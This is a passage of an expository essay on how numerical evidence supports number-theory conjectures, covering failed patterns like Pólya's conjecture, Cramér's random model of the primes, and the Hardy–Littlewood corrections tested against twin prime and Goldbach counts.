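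Pólya's conjecture also had a plausible argument behind it, which assumed that composite numbers are equally likely to have an odd or an even number of prime factors. Since every prime has an odd number (one), numbers of the odd kind should then lead. But composites do not split evenly: up to 10, the two kinds tie even though four of the numbers are primes. Mathematicians also had a theoretical reason to doubt the conjecture. Baker reports that it would imply exact linear relations among the heights of the zeta function's zeros, which they considered unlikely.

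### Terms that grow too slowly to see

In both patterns a steady lean competes with a swing. Li(x) is too high partly because it estimates the number of primes plus half the number of their squares, along with smaller fractions of higher powers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so their squares account for 84 of the excess of 129 at a million. This lean grows like √x / log x. The zeros of the zeta function add waves, which usually cancel in part but sometimes line up. Littlewood proved that the resulting swings reach, infinitely often in each direction, a fixed multiple of

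√x × log log log x / log x.

The swings therefore grow relative to the lean by a factor of log log log x. This factor tends to infinity, so the swings must eventually exceed the lean, but it grows very slowly. It is only 1.0 at a million, 1.3 at 4 × 10¹⁸, 1.9 at 10³¹⁶ and 2.3 at 10⁹⁵⁰⁰. Nobody could tell such a factor from a constant by looking at a table, so a pattern can seem perfect throughout the range of computation and still be false.

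In Pólya's problem, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, there is a bias of about 0.68√x towards numbers with an odd number of prime factors. At the smallest counterexample the bias is about 20,600, and the oscillating terms cancelled all of it. The closely related Mertens conjecture also proved false.

### Are small numbers a biased sample?

The variety among numbers that Frege and Leibniz pointed out need not undermine induction if the cases checked are as varied as the numbers as a whole. In 2007 Baker argued that the cases checked are always a biased sample. He called a number minute if people can write it in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents on exponents. Every case that anyone can check is minute, but infinitely many numbers are not. Size also affects a number's properties. For example, no number between 200 and 300 has more than eight prime factors, counting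 repeats, while 10¹⁰ has twenty. Baker concluded that checked cases alone should not increase anyone's confidence in a universal statement about numbers.

Critics replied that scientists also observe only the small part of the world near them in space and time. Baker answers that nearness depends on the observer and gives no reason to expect matter to behave differently, whereas smallness belongs to the number itself and affects its behaviour. His 2007 article gave π(x) < Li(x) as its one example of a pattern that might hold for every minute number and then fail. He has since withdrawn the example, because the pattern is known to fail somewhere below about 10³¹⁶, which is itself a minute number.

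Paseau's paper distinguishes three worries that the word "bias" covers. Suppose doctors have tested a vaccine only on children under ten. One critic thinks that the older the subject, the better the evidence. Another thinks that young children are peculiar and that adults of any age would do. A third would object equally to a trial confined to people in their thirties, because any single age group is unrepresentative. Similarly, sceptics about small numbers can hold that the larger the case, the better the evidence, distrust small numbers in particular, or distrust evidence from any single range.

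The preference for ever larger cases is hard to reconcile with a positive credence in the universal statement. If the cases are independent, credence in the universal statement is the product of the credences in its cases. If they are not, each factor is the credence in one case given that all the earlier ones hold. If these factors are below 1 and never rise as the cases get larger, the product is 0 and stays 0 after any finite amount of checking. Anyone who gives the universal statement a positive credence must therefore trust remote cases more than early ones. In Paseau's example the credences are (1/2)^(1/3), (1/2)^(1/9), (1/2)^(1/27) and so on, or about 0.79, 0.93 and 0.97. Their product is about 0.71, and after ten successes the credence in the universal statement exceeds 0.99999.

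Even if the credences in successive cases rise towards 1, their product can still be 0, as it is under Laplace's rule, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The product is positive only if the doubts about successive cases shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The argument also doesn't show that a conjecture deserves a positive credence. For example, 0 was the right credence for the claim that Li(x) always exceeds π(x), which is false.

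Paseau's other argument requires only that each new case adds some support and that total support cannot exceed 1. An initial stretch of cases must then supply almost all the support that checking can ever give. This is another reason not to prefer larger cases without limit. But the argument doesn't show where that stretch ends, which might be far beyond 4 × 10¹⁸. Paseau accepts that someone who distrusts any single range can agree with all of this.

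### Baker's reversal

By 2024 Baker still thought that small numbers are a biased sample, but he had come to think that the bias makes the evidence stronger. A thousand professional athletes are a better test of a supposed limit on human strength than a thousand people chosen at random, because they are more likely to exceed it. Baker thinks that the numbers up to 1,000 are similarly good for exposing false conjectures.

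Small numbers are good test cases partly because they are varied. Beyond 500², a run of a thousand consecutive numbers may contain no squares, and around 10¹⁵ it may contain no primes. The first thousand numbers contain plenty of both, as well as rare combinations such as 144, the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. They also include the smallest examples of most properties that interest mathematicians, and extreme cases often break rules. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, has to exclude 2, which is even but not the sum of two primes. The claim that every odd number is a prime or a square first fails at 15.

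Baker says only that such checks give substantive support, enough to make it reasonable to look for a proof. He also cites mathematicians' practice of starting with the smallest numbers and working upwards. They hardly ever test a thousand random numbers below a million instead, even where this would be easy and would reduce the bias. This practice is weak evidence because, as Baker acknowledges, small cases take little computation and some calculations, including Pólya's, need all the earlier ones first.

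His argument works well for a rule like the one that fails at 15, because any product of two different odd primes would break that rule, and some of these products are small. But the two broken patterns concern running totals. Whether the even kind leads at 906,150,257 depends on every number up to that point, so 906,150,257 itself needs no unusual property to break the pattern.

Baker makes an exception for conjectures that are more likely to fail for larger numbers. His example is the claim that no number is the sum of two cubes in three different ways, which first fails at 87,539,319. Conjectures about running totals seem to need a similar exception. If so, Pólya's 1,500 cases supported his conjecture less than Baker allows.

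### Why Cantor's table was more persuasive

In 1894 Georg Cantor published a table of the number of ways to write each even number up to 1,000 as a sum of two primes. The table verified no new cases of Goldbach's conjecture, since Desboves had already checked it up to 10,000 in 1885. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on Javier Echeverría's history of the problem, links the new attention to these counts with a dramatic rise in mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture.

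Counting the ways to write an even number as the sum of two primes is more informative than checking that one exists, because the count shows how close the number came to being a counterexample. There are only two ways for 68, 7 + 61 and 31 + 37. The counts fluctuate (60 has six), but they tend to rise. In the range of Cantor's table, the last even number with only one way is 12, the last with two is 68 and the last with three is 128. Around 100,000, every even number has at least 500.

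A counterexample would need a count of zero, so it was most likely to turn up among the small numbers mathematicians checked first. In his 2023 article, Paseau compares the conjecture to a climber who has got past the steepest part of the mountain. The trend is itself an induction from small cases, but he thinks this circularity is harmless for anyone who doesn't reject induction altogether.

The modern computation also measured how easily each even number n satisfied the conjecture, by finding the smallest prime p such that n − p is also prime. Up to 4 × 10¹⁸, the largest p needed was 9,781, for n = 3,325,581,707,333,960,528. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ primes below half of that n, but the program had to try only the first 1,206. Llorente-Saguer's program tested the single number 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and found two primes that sum to it, the smaller of which is 47,717, using a primality test with a very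 small chance of error.

A growing margin must also be large compared with its fluctuations, though, since the excess of Li(x) over π(x) grew too. That excess grew about fourfold from x = 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ and about twelvefold from 10¹⁰ to 10¹², although √x / log x grew about eightfold both times. Its fluctuations were therefore comparable in size to its underlying trend.

For Goldbach's conjecture, the errors in the predicted counts are much smaller than a counterexample would require. A formula based on a random model of the primes predicts that an even number near 10¹⁰ can be written as a sum of two primes in at least 27 million ways, counting the two orders of each pair separately. According to the project's page, a refined version of this formula is off by at most 40,150 up to that point. A counterexample there would require an error nearly 700 times as large.

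### What to ask before counting cases

The number of successes means little until one knows what kind of test each case was. Several questions help to decide this:

- Could a counterexample have appeared in the range? Perfect numbers equal the sum of their smaller divisors, and the conjecture that they are all even has only three cases below 1,000: 6, 28 and 496. Ochem and Rao proved in 2012 that an odd one would have to exceed 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so a search among smaller numbers cannot test the conjecture at all.
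- Does each case depend on one number, or on a total that builds up over all the earlier ones?
- How easily did each case pass, and is the margin growing faster than the fluctuations? Legendre's conjecture says that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)². The expected number of such primes is about N / log N, or roughly 145 when N is 1,000, so this conjecture is also most at risk among small numbers.
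- Could a term like log log x eventually reverse the pattern? Theory has to answer this, because a computation will not reveal such a term.
- Has anyone proved the statement for all sufficiently large numbers? In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov did this for the claim that every odd number from 7 on is the sum of three primes. One early bound for "sufficiently large" had almost seven million digits, far beyond any computation. Harald Helfgott's work of 2013 brought the bound down to about 10²⁷, and computers could check the remaining cases, which completed the proof.

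## Building a random model: Cramér's primes

The predicted counts for Goldbach's conjecture come from treating the primes as if someone had picked them at random. Number theorists often make predictions this way. Terence Tao, quoted in Schneider (2026), describes such models as so effective that analytic number theorists can confidently predict the answers to many of their open problems. The simplest model goes back to Harald Cramér's *On the order of magnitude of the difference between consecutive prime numbers* (1936). *The exceptional set of the Goldbach problem* (2026), a survey, still starts from the same idea before refining it.

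### An urn for every number

Cramér imagined an endless row of urns, one for each whole number, containing black and white balls. For every n from 3 on, the chance of drawing a white ball from urn n is 1/log n, the density of primes near n according to the prime number theorem. The chance is 0.91 for 3, 0.22 for 100 and 0.07 for a million. One ball is drawn from each urn, and the numbers of the urns that yield a white ball form a random set that models the primes. The draws are independent, so the result for 101 has no effect on the chance for 103. For n = 2 the formula gives 1.44, which is too large to be a probability. Cramér left the contents of the first two urns open, and *The Distribution of Maximal Prime Gaps in Cramér's Probabilistic Model of Primes* (Kourbatov, 2014) makes 2 certain to be prime.

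Cramér then looked for statements that hold for the random set with probability 1. Such a statement may have exceptions, but their total probability is 0, like that of a fair coin landing heads forever. The last step is to conjecture that the statement also holds for the primes. In the passage Kourbatov quotes, Cramér warns that "we cannot in general conclude" this, but adds that other methods may sometimes prove the result later.

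The warning is necessary because the primes are an exceptional outcome in at least one respect. Pintz (2007) notes in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes* that, with probability 1, the random set contains about as many even numbers as odd ones. Only one prime is even, so a statement can be certain in the model and false of the primes. Anyone who uses the model has to judge whether the statement depends on something the model leaves out.

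The expected size of the random set up to x is the sum of 1/log n over the numbers up to x. *Prime number heuristics* (Ekedahl, 2005) compares this sum with the true count of primes. The last column below adds the standard deviation, which measures how much the set's size typically differs from its expected value.

| x | Primes up to x | Expected in the model | Difference | Standard deviation in the model |
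|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 1,229 | 1,246 | 17 | 33 |
| 10⁶ | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 269 |
| 10⁸ | 5,761,455 | 5,762,209 | 754 | 2,330 |
| 10¹⁰ | 455,052,511 | 455,055,615 | 3,104 | 20,840 |

The counts roughly agree because Cramér took the density 1/log n from the prime number theorem, but that theorem would allow much larger differences than these. At 10¹⁰, the true count is only about 15% of a standard deviation from the model's expected value, which is, if anything, closer than a random set would typically come.

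The model also bears on the Riemann hypothesis. Banks, Ford and Tao (2019) point out in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* that, with probability 1, the number of elements up to x in the random set differs from the logarithmic integral by at most a little more than √x. The corresponding statement about the primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so anyone who thinks the primes are typical in this respect should believe the hypothesis.

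### Finitely many or infinitely many

Many conjectures say that infinitely many numbers of some kind exist, or only finitely many. For these, number theorists use a lemma named after Émile Borel and Francesco Cantelli. Táfula (2015), in *An elementary heuristic for Hardy-Littlewood extended Goldbach's conjecture*, states it for a sequence of events with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on:

- If the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.
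- If the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

The finite case holds because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, which would be infinite if there were a positive chance of infinitely many happening. In the infinite case, the chance that no event happens after any given point in the sequence is the product of the later factors (1 − p), which is at most e raised to minus the sum of the later p's. That sum is infinite, so the chance is 0.

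Independence is needed only when the probabilities add up to infinity. For example, if we toss a coin once and let every event in the sequence be "the coin landed heads", the probabilities add up to infinity, but half the time none of the events happens.

The Borel–Cantelli rule is a heuristic version of this lemma for fixed objects such as the primes. A number theorist uses the model to give each case a probability, then adds the probabilities up. She expects infinitely many cases to hold if the sum is infinite, finitely many if it is finite, and none if it is far below 1. The lemma requires independence, but the rule requires only that she know of no reason for the cases to depend strongly on one another. This weaker requirement makes the rule usable, but it also makes the rule's predictions depend partly on what she knows.

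### Twin primes

In the model, n and n + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(log n × log(n + 2)), or roughly 1/(log n)². Since (log n)² is always smaller than n, 1/(log n)² is larger than 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the sum of 1/(log n)² is too, and the rule gives infinitely many twin primes. Pairs that share a number are not independent, but the lemma still applies because one can keep only pairs that don't overlap and the sum remains infinite.

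The model also predicts about x/(log x)² twin prime pairs up to x, which gives a search for twin primes the predicted rate it needs to count as a test. In Ekedahl's table, the model's expected number of pairs up to a million is 6,246, and the actual number is 8,169. Up to ten million, the expected number is 44,499 and the actual number is 58,980. The model is too low by about the same factor each time, 1.31 and then 1.33. A correction for divisibility by small primes accounts for this factor. The model still predicts infinitely many twin primes after the correction, because multiplying an infinite sum by 1.3 leaves it infinite.

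The same calculation also predicts infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is prime, since the probability is again about 1/(log n)². That prediction is wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Using the model to argue that there are infinitely many twin primes therefore requires a judgment that nothing similar rules out n and n + 2. The counts support that judgment, since twin primes continue to appear at a steady multiple of the predicted rate.

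### Fermat numbers

Fermat numbers have the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. The first five, for n = 0 to 4, are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. All are prime, and Fermat thought the rest were too. Euler showed in 1732 that the next one, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417.

The logarithm of the nth Fermat number is about 0.693 × 2ⁿ, so the model gives it a probability of about 1.44/2ⁿ of being prime. These probabilities halve at each step. Their sum over all n is about 2.9, a calculation that appears in *Goldbach* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, and by the Borel–Cantelli rule only finitely many Fermat numbers are prime. Mathematicians have shown that those from n = 5 to n = 32 are composite. The expected number of primes among the rest is

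1.44 × (1/2³³ + 1/2³⁴ + 1/2³⁵ + …) = 1.44/2³² ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Leaving out the later Fermat numbers for which someone had found a factor by 2016 lowers this to about 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰.

However, every prime factor of the nth Fermat number (for n ≥ 2) is 1 more than a multiple of 2ⁿ⁺², so no small prime can divide it. This makes it more likely to be prime than a typical number of its size. The first five Fermat numbers are all prime, but the uncorrected model gives this only about one chance in 300. Accounting for the fact that they are odd raises the chance to about one in 22. Correcting only for the missing small factors raises the expected number of new Fermat primes to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

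The primes that can divide a Fermat number also seem to do so unusually often, which has the opposite effect. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, try to account for both effects. They estimate how many numbers near a given Fermat number have only prime factors of the permitted form, and what share of these are prime. This gives a probability of at most about 4/2ⁿ, and summing from n = 33 onward gives 1/2³⁰, slightly less than one billionth. That is under three times the uncorrected figure, so the two effects nearly cancel.

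Their argument assumes a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. It also uses a principle they call the Uniformity Conceit: if something holds for almost all cases, it very probably holds for any particular one, unless there is a good reason it should not. Cramér needs a similar principle for his last step, from almost all random sets to the primes.

A good reason can be easy to miss. Ekedahl applies the rule to all numbers of the form 2ᵐ + 1. Each has a probability of about 1.44/m of being prime, and the sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the rule predicts infinitely many primes. But school algebra shows that if m has an odd factor k above 1, then 2^(m/k) + 1 divides 2ᵐ + 1, so 2ᵐ + 1 is composite. This leaves only powers of 2 as exponents, which produce the Fermat numbers. The rule then predicts only finitely many primes, probably just the five that Fermat knew.

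### The largest gaps

Cramér introduced the model to study the gaps between consecutive primes. The average gap near x is about log x, which is about 41 when x is 10¹⁸. The model predicts how much longer the largest gaps are.

Near x, each number is composite with probability 1 − 1/log x. The chance that h numbers in a row are all composite is therefore

(1 − 1/log x)ʰ ≈ e^(−h/log x).

A run of composites three times as long as the average gap has a probability of about e⁻³, or 5%. For a run of length c(log x)², where c is a constant, the probability is e^(−c log x), which equals x⁻ᶜ. There are about x places up to x where such a run could start, so the expected number of runs is roughly x × x⁻ᶜ = x¹⁻ᶜ. As x increases, this number grows without limit if c is below 1 and shrinks to zero if c is above 1, so the largest gaps should be about (log x)².

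Cramér used the Borel–Cantelli lemma to make this exact. With probability 1, infinitely many gaps in the random set exceed c(log x)² if c is below 1, but only finitely many do if c is above 1. Cramér's conjecture is that the same holds for the primes.

The record gaps fit this prediction fairly well. Banks and colleagues report that the largest gap up to 10¹⁸, relative to (log x)², is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371, which is 92% of (log x)². According to Kourbatov, the only gaps up to 4 × 10¹⁸ that exceed the square of the logarithm of the preceding prime are those after 2, 3 and 7. The best proved upper bound is much weaker, at a constant times x^0.525. At 10¹⁸, x^0.525 is about 2.8 billion, while (log x)² is about 1,700. The known gaps are not enough to confirm that the constant in Cramér's prediction is exactly 1, and models that allow for divisibility suggest it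 is at least 1.12.

### Goldbach's conjecture

An even number n is the sum of two primes if, for some k, both k and n − k are prime. In the model, the probability that both are prime for a given k is 1/(log k × log(n − k)). Adding these probabilities over all k, Táfula obtains about n/(log n)² ways to write n as a sum of two primes, counting the two orders separately. At 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer search stopped, log n is 42.8 and the formula gives 2.2 × 10¹⁵ ways, or about 10¹⁵ pairs if order is ignored.

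For n to be a counterexample, no pair k and n − k can consist of two primes. Different pairs have no number in common, so they are independent in the model, and the chance that all of them fail is about exp(−10¹⁵), a decimal with more than 400 trillion zeros after the point. Larger even numbers have more prime pairs on average, so they are less likely to be counterexamples. Adding up the chances for all even numbers beyond 4 × 10¹⁸ multiplies the figure by only about 2,000, which makes no practical difference. Correcting for divisibility raises the expected number of prime pairs for every even number, which strengthens the argument.

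Farhadian (2025), in *Goldbach Conjecture*, derives exp(−10¹⁵) from a similar count and presents it as an upper bound on the probability that the conjecture fails. Since the calculation uses only the density of the primes, Farhadian conjectures that for any set with nearly the same number of members as the primes up to each x, every large enough even number is a sum of two members. In an experiment that moved each prime up or down by 1 at random, every even number above 40 and up to 2 × 10⁸ was still a sum of two members of the new set.

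But the density of a set does not settle which even numbers are sums of two of its members. Moving every prime from 5 onward up to the next multiple of 3 gives a new set, in which 5 becomes 6, 7 becomes 9 and 11 becomes 12. No two primes land on the same number, and up to any x the new set has almost exactly as many members as there are primes. But the sum of two members is always a multiple of 3, so two thirds of all even numbers are not such sums. The calculation behind exp(−10¹⁵) would apply equally to this set. Random shifts pass the test because they are random, while the primes are a fixed set and could in principle have some regularity that affects their sums.

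### From the model's probability to a credence

The figure exp(−10¹⁵) is the probability of a counterexample in Cramér's random set. Someone certain that the primes resemble this set in the relevant way could reasonably assign the same probability to a counterexample among the primes. Táfula calls the inference from the random set to the primes a "leap of faith", and the post on Lipton's blog calls it "interesting nonsense".

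A credence has to allow for the possibility that the model is misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that a number theorist is 99.9% sure that the model is a good guide to Goldbach's conjecture, and that she would give a counterexample a 1% chance if it is not. Her credence in a counterexample is then

0.999 × exp(−10¹⁵) + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001.

Almost all of this probability comes from her doubt about the model. Replacing exp(−10¹⁵) with one in a trillion would leave the answer at 0.00001, but doubling her doubt about the model would double it. To justify a credence as low as exp(−10¹⁵), she would have to be more certain that the model isn't misleading than any evidence could make her. Even the chance of a mistake in the computer search is far greater than exp(−10¹⁵).

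Doubt about the model matters just as much for the other conjectures. In the model, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1, so a number theorist whose credence is 0.95 is expressing doubt only about the model. Boklan and Conway joke that quantum computers may allow someone to update their title from a billionth to a trillionth by testing more Fermat numbers. That update would hardly change the credence of anyone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Fermat numbers have some unknown tendency to be prime.

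Searching further for a Goldbach counterexample therefore can't greatly lower our credence that one exists unless the search also tests the model, for instance by counting the pairs of primes that sum to each even number and comparing that count with the model's prediction.

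## Correcting the model for divisibility by small primes

Cramér's model predicts more than 6,000 pairs of primes n and n + 1 up to a million, but the only such pair is 2 and 3.

The urn model has the right density of primes but leaves out divisibility, which links each number's chance of being prime to those of its neighbours. Number theorists correct the model one small prime at a time. For each prime p, they work out how divisibility by p links n and n + d, and multiply the model's prediction by a corresponding factor.

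### One factor for each prime

For twin primes, d = 2. When p = 3, two numbers chosen independently both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. But n and n + 2 both avoid it only if n leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, since n is a multiple of 3 if the remainder is 0, and n + 2 is if the remainder is 1. The true probability is therefore 1/3, which is 3/4 of what independence gives. When p = 2, the correction raises the probability instead. Two independent numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is, so the correction factor is 2.

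The correction for a general distance d depends on whether p divides d. If it does, then p divides n + d exactly when it divides n, and the chance that it divides neither is (p − 1)/p. If p does not divide d, n must avoid two of the p possible remainders, so the chance is (p − 2)/p. Independence would give ((p − 1)/p)² in both cases. Dividing the actual chance by this gives a correction factor of p/(p − 1) when p divides d and 1 − 1/(p − 1)² when it does not.

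| Prime | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 6 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 5 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 15/16 | 5/4 |
| 7 | 35/36 | 35/36 | 35/36 | 35/36 |
| All primes together | 0 | 1.320 | 2.641 | 3.521 |

For d = 1 the product is zero, which removes the absurd prediction. For d = 2 it is 1.320, which explains why the model's twin prime counts were too low by a factor of 1.31 to 1.33. Larger primes hardly change the product. The factor for 101, for example, is 0.9999. Multiplying the factors is valid for any fixed list of primes, because knowing a number's remainder on division by one prime, such as 3, doesn't help predict its remainder on division by another, such as 5.

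The twin prime constant collects the factors for the odd primes:

C₂ = (1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/4²)(1 − 1/6²)(1 − 1/10²) … ≈ 0.6602.

The corrected prediction for any even d is then

number of primes q ≤ x with q + d also prime ≈ 2C₂ × D × ∫₂ˣ dt/(log t)²,

where D is the product of (p − 1)/(p − 2) over the odd primes p that divide d. For twin primes D is 1. This is the Hardy–Littlewood prime-pairs conjecture. More exactly, it states that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows, which would imply infinitely many pairs at every even distance.

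The same factors apply to Goldbach's conjecture, with d replaced by the even number to be split. They help explain why 60, which is divisible by 3 and 5, can be written as a sum of two primes in six ways, while 68 can be written as one in only two.

Hardy and Littlewood reached the formula in 1922 by a different route, the circle method, in *Partitio numerorum. III*. Maynard's *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (2019) explains that the method expresses the number of pairs as an integral over a variable θ from 0 to 1. The integrand is large near fractions with small denominators, where mathematicians can estimate it from known results about primes and remainders. These stretches contribute exactly the predicted count. The contributions from the rest of the range should nearly cancel, but nobody can prove that they do. The agreement between the two routes is encouraging, although they are not fully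 independent, since both assume that only small divisors connect n with n + d.

### Pólya's test up to thirty million

Pólya presented the formula in 1959 as an exercise in induction. The Lehmers had counted the pairs of primes up to 30 million that differ by d, for each even d up to 70. They found 152,892 pairs at distance 2 (the twin primes) and 304,867 at distance 6. Pólya divided each count by the one for distance 2 and invited his readers to find the pattern. The ratio is close to 1 when d is a power of 2. Tripling d roughly doubles the ratio, unless d is already a multiple of 3.

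In these ratios the integral and C₂ cancel, leaving only D. For distance 6, the predicted ratio is 2 and the observed ratio is 1.9940. For distance 30, the predicted ratio is 2 × 4/3 = 2.6667 and the observed ratio is 2.6632. The largest error in the 34 comparisons is less than 0.4%, at distance 56, where the predicted ratio is 1.2 and the observed ratio is 1.1957.

The 34 ratios are not independent tests, because they all share a denominator, the twin prime count, which is slightly above its own prediction. This partly explains why 32 of them are slightly low. *A new look at Pólya's prime gap heuristics* (2017) extended the comparison to distances up to 256 and primes up to a trillion, and again confirmed the formula.

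### The gap in the derivation

The ratios do not test the predicted absolute number of pairs. To obtain that number, Pólya tried to derive even the density of the primes from divisibility. He multiplied together the chances (p − 1)/p that each prime p does not divide x, and then had to decide at which prime to stop.

Multiplying the factors (1 − 1/p) over all primes p up to x gives a density of 0.561/log x, which is too low, since the true density of primes near x is about 1/log x. A number up to x is already prime if no prime up to √x divides it, but taking the product only up to √x gives 1.123/log x, which is too high. For pairs the error is squared, so the two products would predict about 48,200 and 192,700 twin prime pairs up to 30 million.

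Divisibility by one large prime is not independent of divisibility by another. No positive integer up to a million is divisible by 101, 103 and 107 at once, because their product is 1,113,121, yet multiplying the separate probabilities gives a positive chance of finding one. Independence holds for a fixed list of primes but fails when the list grows with x.

Pólya corrected the model by considering divisibility only by primes up to x raised to the power 0.5615. He chose this exponent, which is e^(−γ), where γ ≈ 0.5772 is Euler's constant, because it produces the correct density of primes, 1/log x. Using the same cut-off for pairs of primes gave him the Hardy–Littlewood formula. He admitted that he did not understand why the trick worked, and compared it to physicists' early use of quanta.

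Maynard's version of the argument avoids the cut-off by starting from the density 1/log x and correcting only for dependence between the two numbers. For the Goldbach version, Hardy and Littlewood proved that if the counts have the predicted form, the constant must be 2C₂, because adding up the counts for all even numbers gives the total number of pairs of primes, which the prime number theorem already determines. In 1871 J. J. Sylvester had proposed a constant 1.123 times too large, and an argument of Viggo Brun's led to one 1.261 times too large. Either constant would imply more pairs of primes than exist.

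A similar check is to average the correction factor over distances. The factor is 0 for odd distances and averages 1.93 over the even distances up to 70. The average over even distances tends to 2 as more are included, so the average over all distances tends to 1. The correction moves pairs from some distances to others without changing the plain model's overall total.

Banks and colleagues later used a cut-off of the same size in a random model. For each prime p below the cut-off, they choose a remainder at random and delete every number that has that remainder when divided by p. They proved that, with probability 1, the surviving numbers obey the Hardy–Littlewood formula with an error of roughly √x. Using such a cut-off is therefore at least consistent, though they too choose it to match the known density of the primes.

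### The predicted number of twin primes

The integral of 1/(log t)² up to 30 million is about 115,722. This is roughly the plain model's prediction, and it is 24% below the Lehmers' count of 152,892. Multiplying the integral by 2C₂ gives 152,790, which is 102 (0.07%) below the count.

Replacing the integral with the simpler expression x/(log x)² would spoil the test. The two agree in the limit, but at 30 million the simpler one gives only 133,600 pairs after correction. Using it to estimate the constant from the Lehmers' count would give 1.51 instead of 1.32. Hardy and Littlewood report that Brun made a serious error in this way. They also note that, with the simpler expression, Sylvester's wrong constant fitted better than the right one in the range of their Goldbach table. The error in his constant partly cancelled the error from the simpler expression.

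The table compares the integral formula with longer counts. *Some history about Twin Prime Conjecture* (2012) gives the figures for 10¹⁶, and Maynard gives the rest, except those for 30 million.

| x | Twin prime pairs up to x | Predicted | Difference | Square root of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 205 | 214 | −9 | 14 |
| 10⁶ | 8,169 | 8,248 | −79 | 90 |
| 3 × 10⁷ | 152,892 | 152,790 | +102 | 391 |
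| 10¹⁰ | 27,412,679 | 27,411,417 | +1,262 | 5,236 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,177,209,242,304 | 1,177,208,491,861 | +750,443 | 1,084,993 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,304,195,697,298 | 10,304,192,554,496 | +3,142,802 | 3,210,015 |

If pairs appeared at random at the predicted rate, the count would typically differ from the prediction by about the square root of the count. Every difference in the table is smaller than that.

Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, looked at shorter stretches, dividing ten million numbers into 1,000 intervals and comparing the number of twin primes in each with the prediction. The fit was closer than chance would normally produce. For the stretch starting at 10¹⁰, independent random events would fit this well only about once in 7,700 tries. The corrected model gets the average rate right, but real twin primes are spread somewhat more evenly than random events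 would be.

### Why the count is better evidence than the pairs

By itself, a list of 152,892 twin prime pairs proves only that there are at least that many. The count also tests the formula, which could have predicted a very different number. Under a rival hypothesis that makes every count from 0 to twice the predicted one equally likely, the Lehmers' exact count has a probability of about 1 in 306,000. Under the formula, allowing for random errors of typical size 391, the probability is about 1 in 1,000. The count therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the formula over this rival by about 300. The same calculation at 10¹⁵ gives a factor of about 680,000.

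These factors would be much smaller if someone had adjusted the constant to fit the count, since a formula with an adjustable constant can match any single count. But C₂ comes from arithmetic with remainders, and Hardy and Littlewood published it decades before the Lehmers' count. The same reasoning, also without adjustment, predicts that pairs of primes 6 apart are twice as common as pairs 2 apart.

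But another rival, that twin primes follow the formula up to 10¹⁰⁰ and then stop, predicts the same counts. No feasible count can change the odds between this and the conjecture, so the case against it has to rest on its low prior credence. Goldston (2007), in *Are there infinitely many twin primes?*, argues that the twin prime conjecture could fail if very large numbers, perhaps with more than a million digits, behaved very differently from smaller ones. He finds this incredible because the same rules generate all the whole numbers. He is less comfortable with conjectures that require every large number to avoid some unlikely property.

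The failure of the pattern π(x) < Li(x) does not refute this argument, because that pattern concerned the sign of a small error in an accurate formula. If the twin primes stopped, the error in the formula for counting them would have to grow until it was nearly as large as the prediction. At every power of ten from 10⁴ to 10¹⁶, that error is smaller than the square root of the number of twin prime pairs.

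Pólya compared his readers' position to Newton's when he looked at Kepler's laws, or Niels Bohr's when he looked at Balmer's formula for the light emitted by hydrogen. All of them had a precise formula that fitted the observations and wanted an explanation. The comparison suits the cut-off especially well, because Pólya set it using the density of single primes and then applied it successfully to pairs, as a physicist measures a constant in one experiment and uses it in another.

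The comparison with physics is less apt for what counts as success. Pólya wrote that the criterion of a physical theory is its applicability, and a theory can meet that criterion even if it holds only approximately and only within the range people can observe. The twin prime conjecture extends beyond any such range. Hardy and Littlewood insisted that in number theory "it is only proof that counts", and another conjecture in their paper turned out to be incompatible with a generalization of the twin prime conjecture.

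### From pairs to polynomials

The method extends to longer patterns. One of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3, so the factor for p = 3 is zero, and 3, 5, 7 is the only such triple of primes. For n, n + 2 and n + 6, no factor is zero, so the formula predicts infinitely many triples.

Paul Bateman and Roger Horn generalized the formula in 1962 to polynomials, such as n² + 1. Euler had already raised the question of whether this is prime infinitely often, and nobody has answered it. Since n² + 1 has about twice as many digits as n, its logarithm is about twice as large, and the uncorrected estimate for n up to x is half of Li(x). Remainders then supply the correction. No value of n² + 1 is divisible by 3, which gives a factor of 3/2. Two remainders out of five make it divisible by 5, which gives (3/5)/(4/5) = 3/4. For k polynomials at once, the general factor is

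(1 − w/p) / (1 − 1/p)ᵏ,

where w is the number of remainders of n for which p divides at least one of the values.

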